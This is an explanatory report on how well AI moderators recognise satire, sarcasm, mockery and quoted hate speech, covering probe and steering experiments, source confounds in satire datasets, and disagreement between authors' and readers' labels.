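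The ranking of the models is less trustworthy because the eight models also drafted the questions, which people then checked. GPT-5.5 got 97% on questions it had drafted and 63% on the rest, so how a question is phrased affects the score. The fairly small Qwen 3.5 9B came first with 81% and Claude Opus 4.7 came last with 60%, but these scores aren't enough to conclude that Qwen understands jokes better.

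Models sometimes miss mockery and sometimes see it where there is none. Under a news story about a person with Down syndrome who became a lawyer, someone wrote that Kim Kardashian would collapse when she saw it. The annotators read this as a cynical joke about political correctness, but DeepSeek's model took it as praise for the lawyer. A moderator that made this mistake would leave mockery of disabled people online. In one of Arai and Ren's items, an older sibling asks a younger one struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as a sneer. A platform can't fix both kinds of error by making its moderator stricter or more lenient.

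Some tests have no clear right answer. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) asked what the speaker of an indirect remark was feeling. Models matched the majority label 25% of the time, compared with 54% for people, but the three annotators all agreed on only 14% of the scenarios. What a speaker feels is also different from what the speaker means to communicate, since an angry person and an amused one can both be joking.

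In *PragReST* (2026), extra training raised two small Qwen3 models' scores on four tests of indirect meaning. It isn't clear that such gains would carry over to posts whose writers are trying to mislead the moderator.

### Knowing the intent and acting on it

A model may answer wrongly because it didn't recognize the speaker's intent, or because it recognized the intent but didn't use it. Kwon (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by looking inside the models in *They Infer What You Meant*.

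As a language model reads a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out the reply. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on those numbers, leaving the language model itself unchanged. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. In Kwon's main experiment, this amounts to:

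P(sender wants recognition) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the probe correctly sorts messages it wasn't trained on, the activations contain easily readable information about the sender's intent.

Kwon's messages came from people sharing something they had made, some of whom wanted it recognised as an achievement and others evaluated. Both kinds of message ended with the same words, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but the sentence before differed. A sender who wanted recognition wrote, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one," while one who wanted an evaluation wrote, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

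Kwon used 60 objects and eight phrasings of each intent, then trained the probe on seven pairs of phrasings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier based only on which words appeared scored 48%, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. It also reached 100% in the other five models, which came from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families.

"Be blunt" is an explicit instruction, so the probe might have been detecting instructions instead of intent. Kwon therefore ran a version in which both senders asked for something, either celebration or criticism. The probe's best accuracy was at least 95% in each of the four models tested, compared with 69% for the word classifier.

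In a harder version, nobody stated a wish. The object was either a birthday present for the sender's mother or meant for a portfolio. The probe was 87–95% accurate, but the word classifier reached 65%, so the wording revealed more of the intent than in the easier version. Birthday presents also sound warmer than portfolios. When Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama. There is therefore evidence for unspoken intent, but it is weaker.

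In their replies, however, three of the six models often offered feedback to people who only wanted recognition. The table gives the share of replies that respected this wish before and after Kwon intervened in the model.

| Model | Normal replies | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
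| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The intervention, called steering, tests whether the information can affect the reply. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations at one layer:

new *h* = *h* + *c* × *m* × *w* / |*w*|

The number *c* sets the strength, and *m* is the usual size of the activations at that layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of respectful replies rose from 65% when *c* was 0 to 82% at 0.5 and 98% at 1. Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size in each of two Qwen models, and none changed the replies as much.

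Steering worked only at some layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe identified the intent perfectly from layer 24, but steering helped at layer 28 and barely helped at layer 24. This fits Kwon's view that the model registers the intent before using it to compose a reply. Kwon acknowledges that the result could also reflect how steering works in general, since the study made no comparison with information that the model does act on.

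Steering might have stopped the models from giving feedback. When Kwon steered replies to people who had *asked* for blunt criticism, the share containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in another, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon counters that the steering direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that best predicts whether a reply contains feedback. That shows the two directions differ, but it still looks very much as if steering stopped the Qwen models from giving feedback. The probe results are more convincing than the steering results.

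Probes could also distinguish whether people describing a problem wanted support or practical help, with 71–86% accuracy. But steering the model along the direction the probes identified worked no better than steering it in a random direction.

Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked almost as well as steering, raising the share of respectful replies to 93%. But a vague prompt to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered it to 45%. A policy that tells a moderator to "consider the context" might be similarly unhelpful.

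Kwon did not test satire or moderation. Unlike a hoaxer, the senders in the study had no reason to hide what they wanted. All six models were also small. A moderator might recognize that the recycling headline is a joke and still remove it, but the birdhouse experiments can't show whether this happens.

### When a system reacts to a word

The same gap between words and purposes causes problems when people quote offensive language. Someone who says "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while someone who says "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it.

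HateCheck, a test set of short artificial posts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, includes posts that share vocabulary with hate speech but have a clearly different purpose, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher tested three small models on HateCheck and two other datasets, using different definitions of hate speech in the prompt. The definition affected the results, but not consistently across models or datasets. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends HateCheck's method to Southeast Asian languages.

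Replies that quote harmful claims can mislead even large models. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 labelled 9% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of replies to misinformation as misinformation. These errors were over three times as common when GPT-4 also failed to recognise that the reply was only mentioning the offending phrase.

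GPT-4 tended to mistake replies for misinformation when they contained words such as "vaccine" or "mRNA". It also wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jewish people but only 1% of those defending women. It made more errors on replies that contained quotation marks, even though these are the standard sign that someone is mentioning a phrase. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people quote word for word when the language is especially severe.

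Explaining the distinction in the prompt, giving examples and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced the errors. GPT-4 then wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate speech, down from 8.9%, and still caught 78% of real hate speech, compared with 80% before.

Definitions have helped less with slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by people from the relevant communities. No system reliably agreed with these annotators. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. The systems included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

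The two results are compatible. A reply that quotes a hateful phrase usually contains the rebuttal too, so a prompt can direct the model to it. Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking. The annotators labelled the posts on the assumption that the author belonged to the group, and a definition can't supply that information if it is missing from the post.

AI systems also mistake harsh language for hate speech when nobody is quoting anything. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that AI models rated most hateful. On average across languages, 38% were offensive but didn't attack a protected group.

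In the mayor example, a fact-checker might repost the picture with the words "This 'Caught on camera' photo is fake". The post repeats the hoaxer's image and caption to expose the hoax. A moderator that flags any post with that image or caption would remove the correction along with the hoax.

### Does a moderator have to understand?

Some philosophers would say that no test score can show that a model understands what people mean. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word. In a more recent version by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. It has never seen the things they are talking about, so when a bear attacks one of them and that person asks for help, the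 octopus can't give a useful answer.

Gvoždiak contrasts these with a view that Reto Gubelmann defended in 2024. On this view, an utterance gets its meaning from the norms of the community that uses it, and a model can learn those norms from the traces they leave in text. A satire site's habits would be one example of such norms. If Gubelmann is right, a model doesn't need to have seen a bribe or a bear to learn what people are doing when they joke about one.

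Test results haven't settled the matter. Hu and colleagues thought their models might be relying on patterns in language without representing anyone's thoughts, or might have formed rough representations of what writers believe and want by learning to predict text. Kwon's probes give some support to the second idea, since they worked just as well on two models that had learned to predict text but hadn't yet been trained as assistants. But Searle could reply that a list of numbers that varies with intent is just a more elaborate rulebook.

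Searle's argument matters less for moderation than it seems to. Suppose the man in the room sorts posts instead of answering questions. He leaves the satirist's picture of the mayor online and removes the hoaxer's, and he does equally well with jokes nobody has made before. The satirist loses nothing if the man doesn't understand the joke. On Grice's account, the satirist must have intentions towards the readers, but the moderator isn't the intended audience and only has to work out what is going on between the satirist and the readers.

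The argument about social practice is harder to dismiss. People keep up with new jokes by making them, misreading them and being corrected. Hong and colleagues note that slang on a platform can change within months, so a model trained on last year's posts may misread this year's. This is a good reason to expect errors, but it is still an argument about accuracy, which a platform can check by testing the model on jokes that appeared after its training ended.

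Accurate prediction isn't quite enough, though. A moderator could be right 98% of the time and still make most of its mistakes on posts defending one minority, as GPT-4's uneven error rates suggest. People whose posts are removed also need a reason they can dispute, and an explanation is of little use if it can change while the decision stays the same, as often happened in Chance and Chang's tests. A platform can measure how its moderator's errors are spread across groups and let people appeal removals to its staff, whether or not the model has intentions of its own.

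## Do satire detectors recognise satire or its publisher?

Researchers built programs to detect satirical news well before modern chatbots existed, and some are right more than 95% of the time in tests. But most learned from collections that label everything from *The Onion* as satire and everything from a newspaper as news. A program can do well on such a collection by recognising *The Onion*, without learning anything about satire itself.

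### The first satire detectors

Burfoot and Baldwin began the field with *Automatic Satire Detection* (2009), for which they collected 4,000 newswire reports and 233 satirical articles. They trained a support vector machine mainly on the words in each article. This type of classifier looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. The best version had an F1 of 0.80. It rarely labelled news as satire, but it missed 31% of the satirical articles, mostly subtle ones that require detailed knowledge of the people involved.

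That version also counted the web pages that mentioned all the people and organisations in an article. Real events get wide coverage, so names from a real story should appear together on more pages than a made-up pairing such as a missing Brazilian balloonist and Pink Floyd's flying pig. The count helped the program find only two more of the 100 satirical articles in the test.

Burfoot and Baldwin already worried that their classifier might rely on clues to an article's source, so they went through the articles by hand and deleted outlet names, editorial notes and formatting quirks such as headlines in capitals.

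Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016), in *Fake News or Truth?*, also controlled for subject matter by pairing satirical stories with genuine ones from the same country on closely related topics. For example, they matched a piece in *The Beaverton*, a Canadian satire site, about the "invasive homo sapiens species" with a *Toronto Star* report on an invasive beetle. Their best program used absurdity, grammar and punctuation as cues, and reached an F1 of 0.87 on 360 articles.

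Both programs are long out of date, but later researchers kept labelling articles by outlet. It's cheap, because nobody has to read the articles.

### A shortcut in the labels

Labelling by outlet creates a source confound, a flaw in a dataset that lets a model score well by recognising where an item came from. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states the problem formally for fake news. Each article combines *c*, the content that bears on the question, with *s*, the traces of its publisher's style. If *y* is the correct label, the problem arises when:

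I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in real use

I(s; y), the mutual information between style s and label y, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them, so if the publisher's style is easier to pick up than the relevant content, the model will use the style.

In a popular collection that Verma examined, all the real articles came from Reuters and all the fake ones from other outlets. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. When Verma removed that word, the topic labels and thousands of duplicate articles, a simple classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Even deleting the 1,000 most predictive words left it at 0.926. Deleting outlet names by hand, as Burfoot and Baldwin did, therefore probably leaves most of a publisher's style in place.

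Verma then tried the trained models on a separate collection of short political claims, and they ranked false claims above true ones little better than chance. Some of that drop may instead be because one-line claims look very different from news articles.

Researchers usually split a collection at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out that such a test can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well in both parts.

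### Training a model to ignore the outlet

McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried to stop a model from using the outlet at all. They gathered 329,862 German articles from 15 outlets. Four ordinary news outlets supplied 320,219 of them and 11 satirical sources supplied the other 9,643. The model has three parts:

- The **feature extractor** reads an article and summarises it as a list of numbers.
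- The **satire detector** uses those numbers to decide whether the article is satire.
- The **publication identifier** uses the same numbers to guess which of the 15 outlets published it.

The publication identifier is the adversary. It learns to name the outlet as well as it can, while the feature extractor learns to produce numbers that make this difficult. During training, each part updates its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output:

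θ_s ← θ_s − η × ∂J_s/∂θ_s

θ_p ← θ_p − η × ∂J_p/∂θ_p

θ_f ← θ_f − η × (∂J_s/∂θ_f − λ × ∂J_p/∂θ_f)

- θ_s, θ_p and θ_f are the weights of the satire detector, the publication identifier and the feature extractor.
- J_s is the error in detecting satire and J_p is the error in naming the outlet. Each is the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to the right answer), so confident mistakes cost the most.
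- ∂J/∂θ is the gradient, which measures how the error changes as a weight increases. Subtracting it moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error.
- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step.
- λ sets how strongly training penalises the feature extractor for helping the publication identifier.

The first two lines describe ordinary training. In the third, the minus sign before λ reverses the gradient for naming the outlet, so the update to the feature extractor makes the outlet harder to name.

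The invented example below has three cues that are equally useful for detecting satire but reveal the outlet to different degrees. The last two columns give the value of the bracket in the third line. Training strengthens a cue when this value is negative and weakens it when positive.

| Cue | ∂J_s/∂θ_f | ∂J_p/∂θ_f | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A catchphrase that one site uses | −0.5 | −3.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
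| A mock-official tone that a few sites use | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| An absurd proposal | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.46 | −0.36 |

A small penalty removes only the catchphrase. A large one also removes the mock-official tone, although it is a real sign of satire.

McHardy and colleagues' results on the test articles follow a similar pattern. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Satire precision | Satire recall | Satire F1 | Precision at naming the outlet | F1 at naming the outlet |
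|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the most common answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 37.8 |
| No adversary | 99.0 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 44.2 | 49.3 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.2 | 99.4 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 30.8 | 39.5 |
| Adversary, λ = 0.7 | 85.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

With λ at 0.2, the model detected satire almost as well as before, but its precision at identifying the outlet fell from 44.2% to 30.8%. That is barely better than always predicting "Süddeutsche Zeitung", the newspaper that published over half the articles, and the model predicted it 98.2% of the time.

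McHardy and colleagues also checked which words the model weighted most. One article from the satire site *Der Postillon* begins "Erfurt (dpo)", a parody of the German news agency dpa. Without the adversary, the model focused on "dpo", which only *Der Postillon* uses. Adding the adversary made it ignore "dpo" and focus on the words for "the series of murders".

This isn't clearly an improvement. The phrase "series of murders" could appear in any crime report, while "dpo" is a joke that readers who know dpa will recognise. A second example is more encouraging. In an article about a proposal to let refugees bring their families only if mothers-in-law come too, the model with the adversary picked out the joke, while the one without it spread its attention evenly.

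When McHardy and colleagues raised λ to 0.7, the F1 for satire fell to 56.6%. They concluded that some cues, such as "dpo", reveal both the satire and the outlet. Some overlap is unavoidable in their dataset because each outlet's articles are either all satire or all news, so anyone who knows the outlet also knows the label. A feature extractor that removed every trace of the outlet would also remove everything that separates satire from news.

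Articles from a publication that prints both satire and ordinary news would avoid this problem. One of the 11 satirical sources is the satire section of the newspaper *Die Welt*, but the collection doesn't include *Die Welt*'s ordinary news for comparison.

The fall in precision at naming the outlet is also less informative than it looks, because satirical outlets supplied only 3% of the articles and the figure mainly reflects whether the model can tell one newspaper from another. The model could also use length as a shortcut, since the ordinary articles averaged 663 words and the satirical ones 269. McHardy and colleagues split the articles at random, so every outlet in the test could also appear in training, and their experiment doesn't establish whether the adversary helps with satire from a site the model hasn't seen.

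### Satire from unfamiliar outlets

A more direct test is to keep some outlets out of the training data. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) did this with about 64,000 German articles. When the training and test articles came from the same outlets, a simple classifier had an accuracy of 99.6% and an F1 of 96.9%. The same method also identified an article's publisher 98.4% of the time, even though Stöckl had removed publishers' marks and authors' names.

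Stöckl then trained the classifier without articles from one newspaper and one satire site, and tested it on those two. Accuracy fell to 88.2% and F1 to 76.3%. Judging from the published figures, the classifier mistook about 7% of ordinary articles for satire, up from 0.1%. The publisher's style may not explain the whole drop, because the ordinary training articles had all come from news agencies, so the classifier had never seen newspaper writing.

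French and Romanian researchers built larger tests of this kind. *FreSaDa* (Ionescu and Chifu, 2021) used one French satire site for training and another for testing. *SaRoCo* (Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu, 2021) also used different outlets for training and testing, in Romanian, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. The table compares the best accuracy on unfamiliar outlets in each language with the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

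| Language | Always choosing the more common label | Full articles | Headlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Stöckl) | 75% | 88% | Not tested |
| French (Ionescu and Chifu) | 50% | 97% | 74% |
| Romanian (Rogoz and colleagues) | 51% | 73% | 68% |

The French result is good evidence that satire sites share some traits, since the classifier was trained on a different site from those it was tested on. Its best version also used unlabelled articles from the test outlets, but it reached 96.5% without them. Some of the shared traits have little to do with humour. One French model associated satire with vague words such as "plusieurs" (several) and news with months and days of the week, so a hoaxer could get past it by leaving out the dates.

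A result from a single satire site can also be due to chance. *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims* (2021) tested detection on unfamiliar outlets. Satire was the easiest category to detect in one dataset but not in another, where each test set contained only one satire source.

The headline scores matter more for moderation, because many people on social media see only a headline. Ten Romanian readers judged 200 of the headlines with the names masked and were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% for the best model. One of the Romanian models mostly picked up slang, insults and popular sayings instead of irony, so it would probably struggle with a deadpan headline like "Mayor insists envelope was for recycling".

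### Reddit communities as labels

Moderators have to tell satire from ordinary news and also from deception. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested ten fairly small language models on this, using the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts, half labelled "satire" and half "fake news". The best model, MiniLM, was 87.6% accurate, and even the smallest models got above 82%.

The titles came from the dataset in *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019), which gives every post the label of its subreddit, a Reddit community devoted to one topic. All the satire came from four subreddits, including one for *The Onion* and one for *Waterford Whispers News*, an Irish satire site. Chhetri and colleagues split the posts at random, so the models could again learn to recognise the source. They acknowledge that their results may not apply outside Reddit.

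The "fake news" labels are even more doubtful. A quarter of all the titles came from subreddits about propaganda posters, invented facts and clickbait. Another quarter came from r/photoshopbattles, where people reply to pictures with edited versions, such as one titled "three corgis larping at the beach". *WISE* treats such posts as intentionally deceptive, but members of that subreddit know the pictures are edited. A model trained on these labels is partly learning to classify jokes as satire or fake news according to which community posted them.

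Nakamura and colleagues checked their labels by having two researchers classify 150 posts into six categories. The researchers' agreement had a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels assigned by outlet have similar problems. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020) found that one "satirical news" source in an earlier dataset was a personal blog containing many ironic film reviews.

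The Reddit dataset also includes r/nottheonion, where people post true stories that sound like satire. *WISE* doesn't use these posts, but separating them from *Onion* headlines would be a harder test, because absurdity alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

### Recognising satire and explaining it

Current language models don't need a satire dataset, because they can judge an article from instructions alone. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, asked models to classify single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites. People had labelled each sentence separately, so a factual sentence in a satirical article didn't have to count as satire. (Their labels record how readers took a sentence, which may differ from what its author meant.)

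The results were modest. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences, and coin-tossing would score about 50% if the two kinds were equally common. GPT-5 mini scored 71.3% on ordinary Romanian sentences. On a checked set of sentences in which software had replaced some parts with English, German, French or Italian, GPT-5 scored 61.1%, GPT-6 Astra 58.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1% and GPT-6 Sol 55.0%.

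These scores probably understate what the models could do with a whole article, because the sentences had no surrounding text and their names were masked. The mixed set was also small, with only 391 versions of at most 50 originals. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that a powerful model will recognise satire from a short quotation.

Models do much better when told that a text is satire and asked to explain it. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satire site. They asked models to name the real event or habit behind each article and explain how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

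One of their prompts used the literary idea of the unreliable narrator. The model had to identify what the article's narrator claims, what the author believes and how the gap between them creates the satire. It also had to choose a type of narrator, such as a "naif", who doesn't see that anything is wrong. This approach resembles Clark and Gerrig's pretence theory of irony.

The prompt helped four small models. Llama-3.1-8B's average score for explaining the *Betoota* articles rose from 2.83 to 3.57. However, a prompt with the same four steps but no mention of narrators worked better in seven of eight comparisons, so the benefit came mainly from breaking the task into steps. The small models also tended to pick the same narrator type whatever they read. Llama usually chose the naif, while Mistral usually chose the "madman", who overreacts to something trivial.

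The narrator prompt barely raised the explanation scores of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were already high. On 100 *Betoota* articles, they averaged 4.91 and 4.98 with the plain prompt, and 5.00 with the narrator prompt. They scored a little lower, between 4.08 and 4.54, for identifying the satire's real target. The exact figures depend on Gemini's judgement, and when three people scored a sample of Llama's explanations, they often disagreed with one another. Still, the GPT-5.6 models were very likely much better at the task than the small models, because the gap in scores is so wide.

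It doesn't follow that the models would have recognised the articles as satire unprompted, since the prompt already identified them as satire. A model told to find satire may also find it where there is none. A useful control would be to ask the model to explain the "satire" in genuine news reports. If it did so just as fluently, its explanations would be poor evidence that it can tell satire from news.

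The small models' mistakes show that a model can explain satire coherently while misunderstanding it. *The Betoota Advocate* joked that Canada, a "struggling" Winter Olympics "minnow nation", had finally won a gold medal. A model scored 4 out of 5 for its coherent account of the gap between narrator and author, but it treated Canada as a real underdog. Another article was about a woman who announces between bouts of scrolling that she will read 20 books this year. A model recognised the article as satire but treated the woman as real, inventing a career and 38,000 Instagram followers for her.

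### Could the models have read the articles before?

All four small models were better at identifying the type of narrator in *The Onion* than in *The Betoota Advocate*. Llama chose an acceptable type for 74% of *Onion* articles and 46% of *Betoota* ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned more about American satire, but they note that the two sites also differ in style and subject matter. They didn't run the GPT-5.6 models on *The Onion*, so their results don't show whether those models have the same gap.

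People have copied, quoted and discussed *The Onion*'s articles online for years, so a model's training data could easily include both an article and explanations of it. The model might then recognise the article as satire because it has memorised that particular story, which would be an even narrower shortcut than recognising the publisher. Removing the site's name wouldn't prevent this.

Satire published after a model's training ended is a better test, provided the model can't look it up. New articles by unknown writers would be better still, because they have no familiar house style. If a model did well on famous articles and poorly on these, memory would be the likely explanation.

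### When the source is fair evidence

A moderator can still consider where an article came from. The Texas Supreme Court gave weight to the *Dallas Observer*'s history of satire. Burfoot and Baldwin observed that satire is marked partly by how unlikely it would be to appear in a reputable news source. According to *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019), Facebook counted content as satire if it came from a known satire publication, or if a reasonable person would understand it as irony or humour with a social message.

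A moderator can legitimately use the source as context when it has reliable information about who posted the particular item and where. A model that guesses the source from the writing and treats the guess as equally reliable is taking a shortcut that can fail, because a hoaxer can copy a satire site's style more easily than post from its account.

A list of known satire sites can handle the easy cases without any AI. A model that judges the text is most useful for posts the list can't settle, such as a new comedian's jokes, a screenshot with the site's name cropped out, or an article from a publication like *Esquire*'s politics blog, which mixes jokes with straight news. Rubin and colleagues noted that on Facebook and Twitter an *Onion* story looks just like one from *The New York Times* unless the reader checks the source. A high score on well-known outlets is therefore weak evidence of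 how well a model will handle these harder posts.

Copied articles cause a different problem. If the news-style account reposts the satire site's article about the mayor as a genuine report, a detector that has learned the site's style will still label it satire. That label fits the original article but not the repost, which is meant to be believed.

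## Whose reading counts when authors and readers disagree?

A repost can need a different label from the original, but a single post is harder to label when its readers and author disagree about what it was. Suppose the satirist means the recycling headline as a joke, a third of the people who see it believe it, and a court decides that a reasonable reader would not have. Whether a moderator is right to call the post satire depends on whether the platform goes by what the author meant, what actual readers believed, or what a reasonable reader would have believed.

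Researchers who test AI moderators choose a standard when they decide who will label the data. Authors can label what they meant (the intended label), or other readers can label how they took the item (the perceived label). Neither is the same as the reasonable-reader test, because courts don't take the author's word for what a message meant and don't poll readers. The best comparisons of intended and perceived labels concern sarcasm.

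### What authors meant and what readers saw

For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had already posted. Contributors also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it plainly. One contributor's tweet thanked someone for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The contributor explained that an author at a book signing had berated them over their story about having a flight to catch. Someone who wasn't there would probably take the tweet as a compliment.

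Three other people then judged each of 459 tweets, and the majority view became the perceived label.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, or 30%. They also saw sarcasm in 111 tweets, 50 of which were not meant to be sarcastic. A moderator that copied these readers would treat some jokes as sincere and excuse some sincere posts as jokes.

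As a detector of what authors meant, the readers' majority has an accuracy of (61 + 322) / 459, or 83%, only slightly more than the 81% that answering "not sarcastic" every time would give. Precision is 61/111, or 0.55, and recall is 61/87, or 0.70, for an F1 of 0.62.

The readers often disagreed with one another too. Oprea and Magdy measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

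κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated but each still used each label as often as before. In the table above, p_o is 0.83. Authors called 19% of the tweets sarcastic and readers 24%, so by chance they would both say "sarcastic" about 5% of the time and "not sarcastic" about 61% of the time. That makes p_e 0.66 and kappa 0.51.

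Between pairs of individual readers, kappa was only 0.36 to 0.39. The comparison slightly favors the authors, because taking the majority of three readers smooths out individual oddities. Even so, readers disagreed with each other as well as with the authors, so any single reader is an unreliable guide to both the author and other readers.

The readers were also paid strangers rather than the authors' followers, who might have known about the book signing. The readers' labels are therefore weak evidence of how each tweet's actual audience took it. The authors' labels have a weakness too, because people asked to find a sarcastic tweet may pick a borderline one and make it sound more sarcastic than it was when they explain it.

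### Does an author's history help?

An account's past posts might supply some of the missing context. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy trained models to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic from its author's previous tweets, without using the tweet itself.

Oprea and Magdy tested models on two collections of tweets, one labelled by authors and the other by readers. In the first, a tweet counted as sarcastic if its author had added a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which the researchers treated as a sign of intent and removed before training. The best model that used only the author's history had an F1 of 0.92 on these tweets, compared with 0.86 for an established model that used the tweet itself. On the reader-labelled tweets, the best history-only model scored 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the model that used the tweet. Oprea and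 Magdy concluded that an author's history predicts intended sarcasm but not perceived sarcasm.

To check whether differences between the collections explained the gap, they relabelled the second one by hashtag. The best history-only score rose from 0.55 to 0.83 on the same 701 tweets. This check is weaker than it looks because hashtags marked 407 of the tweets as sarcastic, while readers marked only 192. If F1 is calculated for the sarcastic class, as in *iSarcasm*, a model that called every tweet sarcastic would score 0.73 with the hashtag labels and 0.43 with the readers' labels. History would then have added about 0.1 over that baseline in both cases. The test portion also contained only 62 tweets.

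The result on the larger collection is more solid, because calling everything sarcastic would have scored about 0.72 there. But hashtags are a poor stand-in for intent. None of the tweets that authors supplied for *iSarcasm* carried a sarcasm hashtag, so the history models may mostly have learned what kind of person uses one. A moderator should plausibly still look at an account's past posts, as the Texas Supreme Court did with the *Dallas Observer*, but this study supports that only modestly.

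### Which labels do current models match?

Recent scores for sarcasm detection mostly measure agreement with readers. The table shows results for several models and the source of the labels. The GPT-5 figures come from *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Material | Who supplied the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Two sets of online debate posts | Readers | 70% and 75% accuracy |
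| GPT-5 | Television dialogue | Readers | 71% accuracy |
| GPT-5 | Tweets | Readers, after a search by hashtag | 73% accuracy |
| GPT-4o | Television dialogue, larger set | Readers | 0.67 average F1 |
| BERT | Replies to imagined situations | Readers | 0.73 F1 |
| BERT | The same replies | Authors | 0.68 F1 |

The last two rows come from Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*. They asked people to imagine situations involving a friend called Steve and type a reply. In one situation, Steve gives them a watering can although they own no plants, and one person replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The writers rated how sarcastic their own replies were only after finishing all of them, so the rating task couldn't prompt sarcasm. Other people then rated the same replies.

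BERT and two similar models, all small and old, matched readers' ratings better than authors' ratings every time. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a language model may be like an observer, who must infer a speaker's motives from outside. The number of ratings could also explain this result. Each reply had one author's rating but four or six readers' ratings, and combining several ratings produces a steadier label that is easier to learn.

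Models newer than GPT-5 probably score higher, but higher scores on these collections would show better agreement with annotators, not necessarily with authors. The same is true of gains from better methods. Liu, Zhou and colleagues split the work among several copies of GPT-4o, each looking for a different sign of sarcasm, and average accuracy rose from 69% to 78%. *RAM-SD* (2026) reports a similar gain from a similar design. Both systems also used labelled examples from the collections they were tested on, so they may partly have learned the annotators' habits. On tweets, 97% of the errors in *RAM-SD* were sincere posts that the system called sarcastic, which the paper attributes to surface features such as hashtags and mentions of other users.

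Models also disagree with one another. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 labelled 11,024 podcast passages for sarcasm and disagreed on 26% of them. Two people then judged the disputed passages. They agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.58), although they could hear the speakers' tone and had read the models' explanations. In *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025), 12 vision-language models judged 2,409 posts with pictures. The answers varied by model and by prompt, and the models often chose "neutral" when that was an option.

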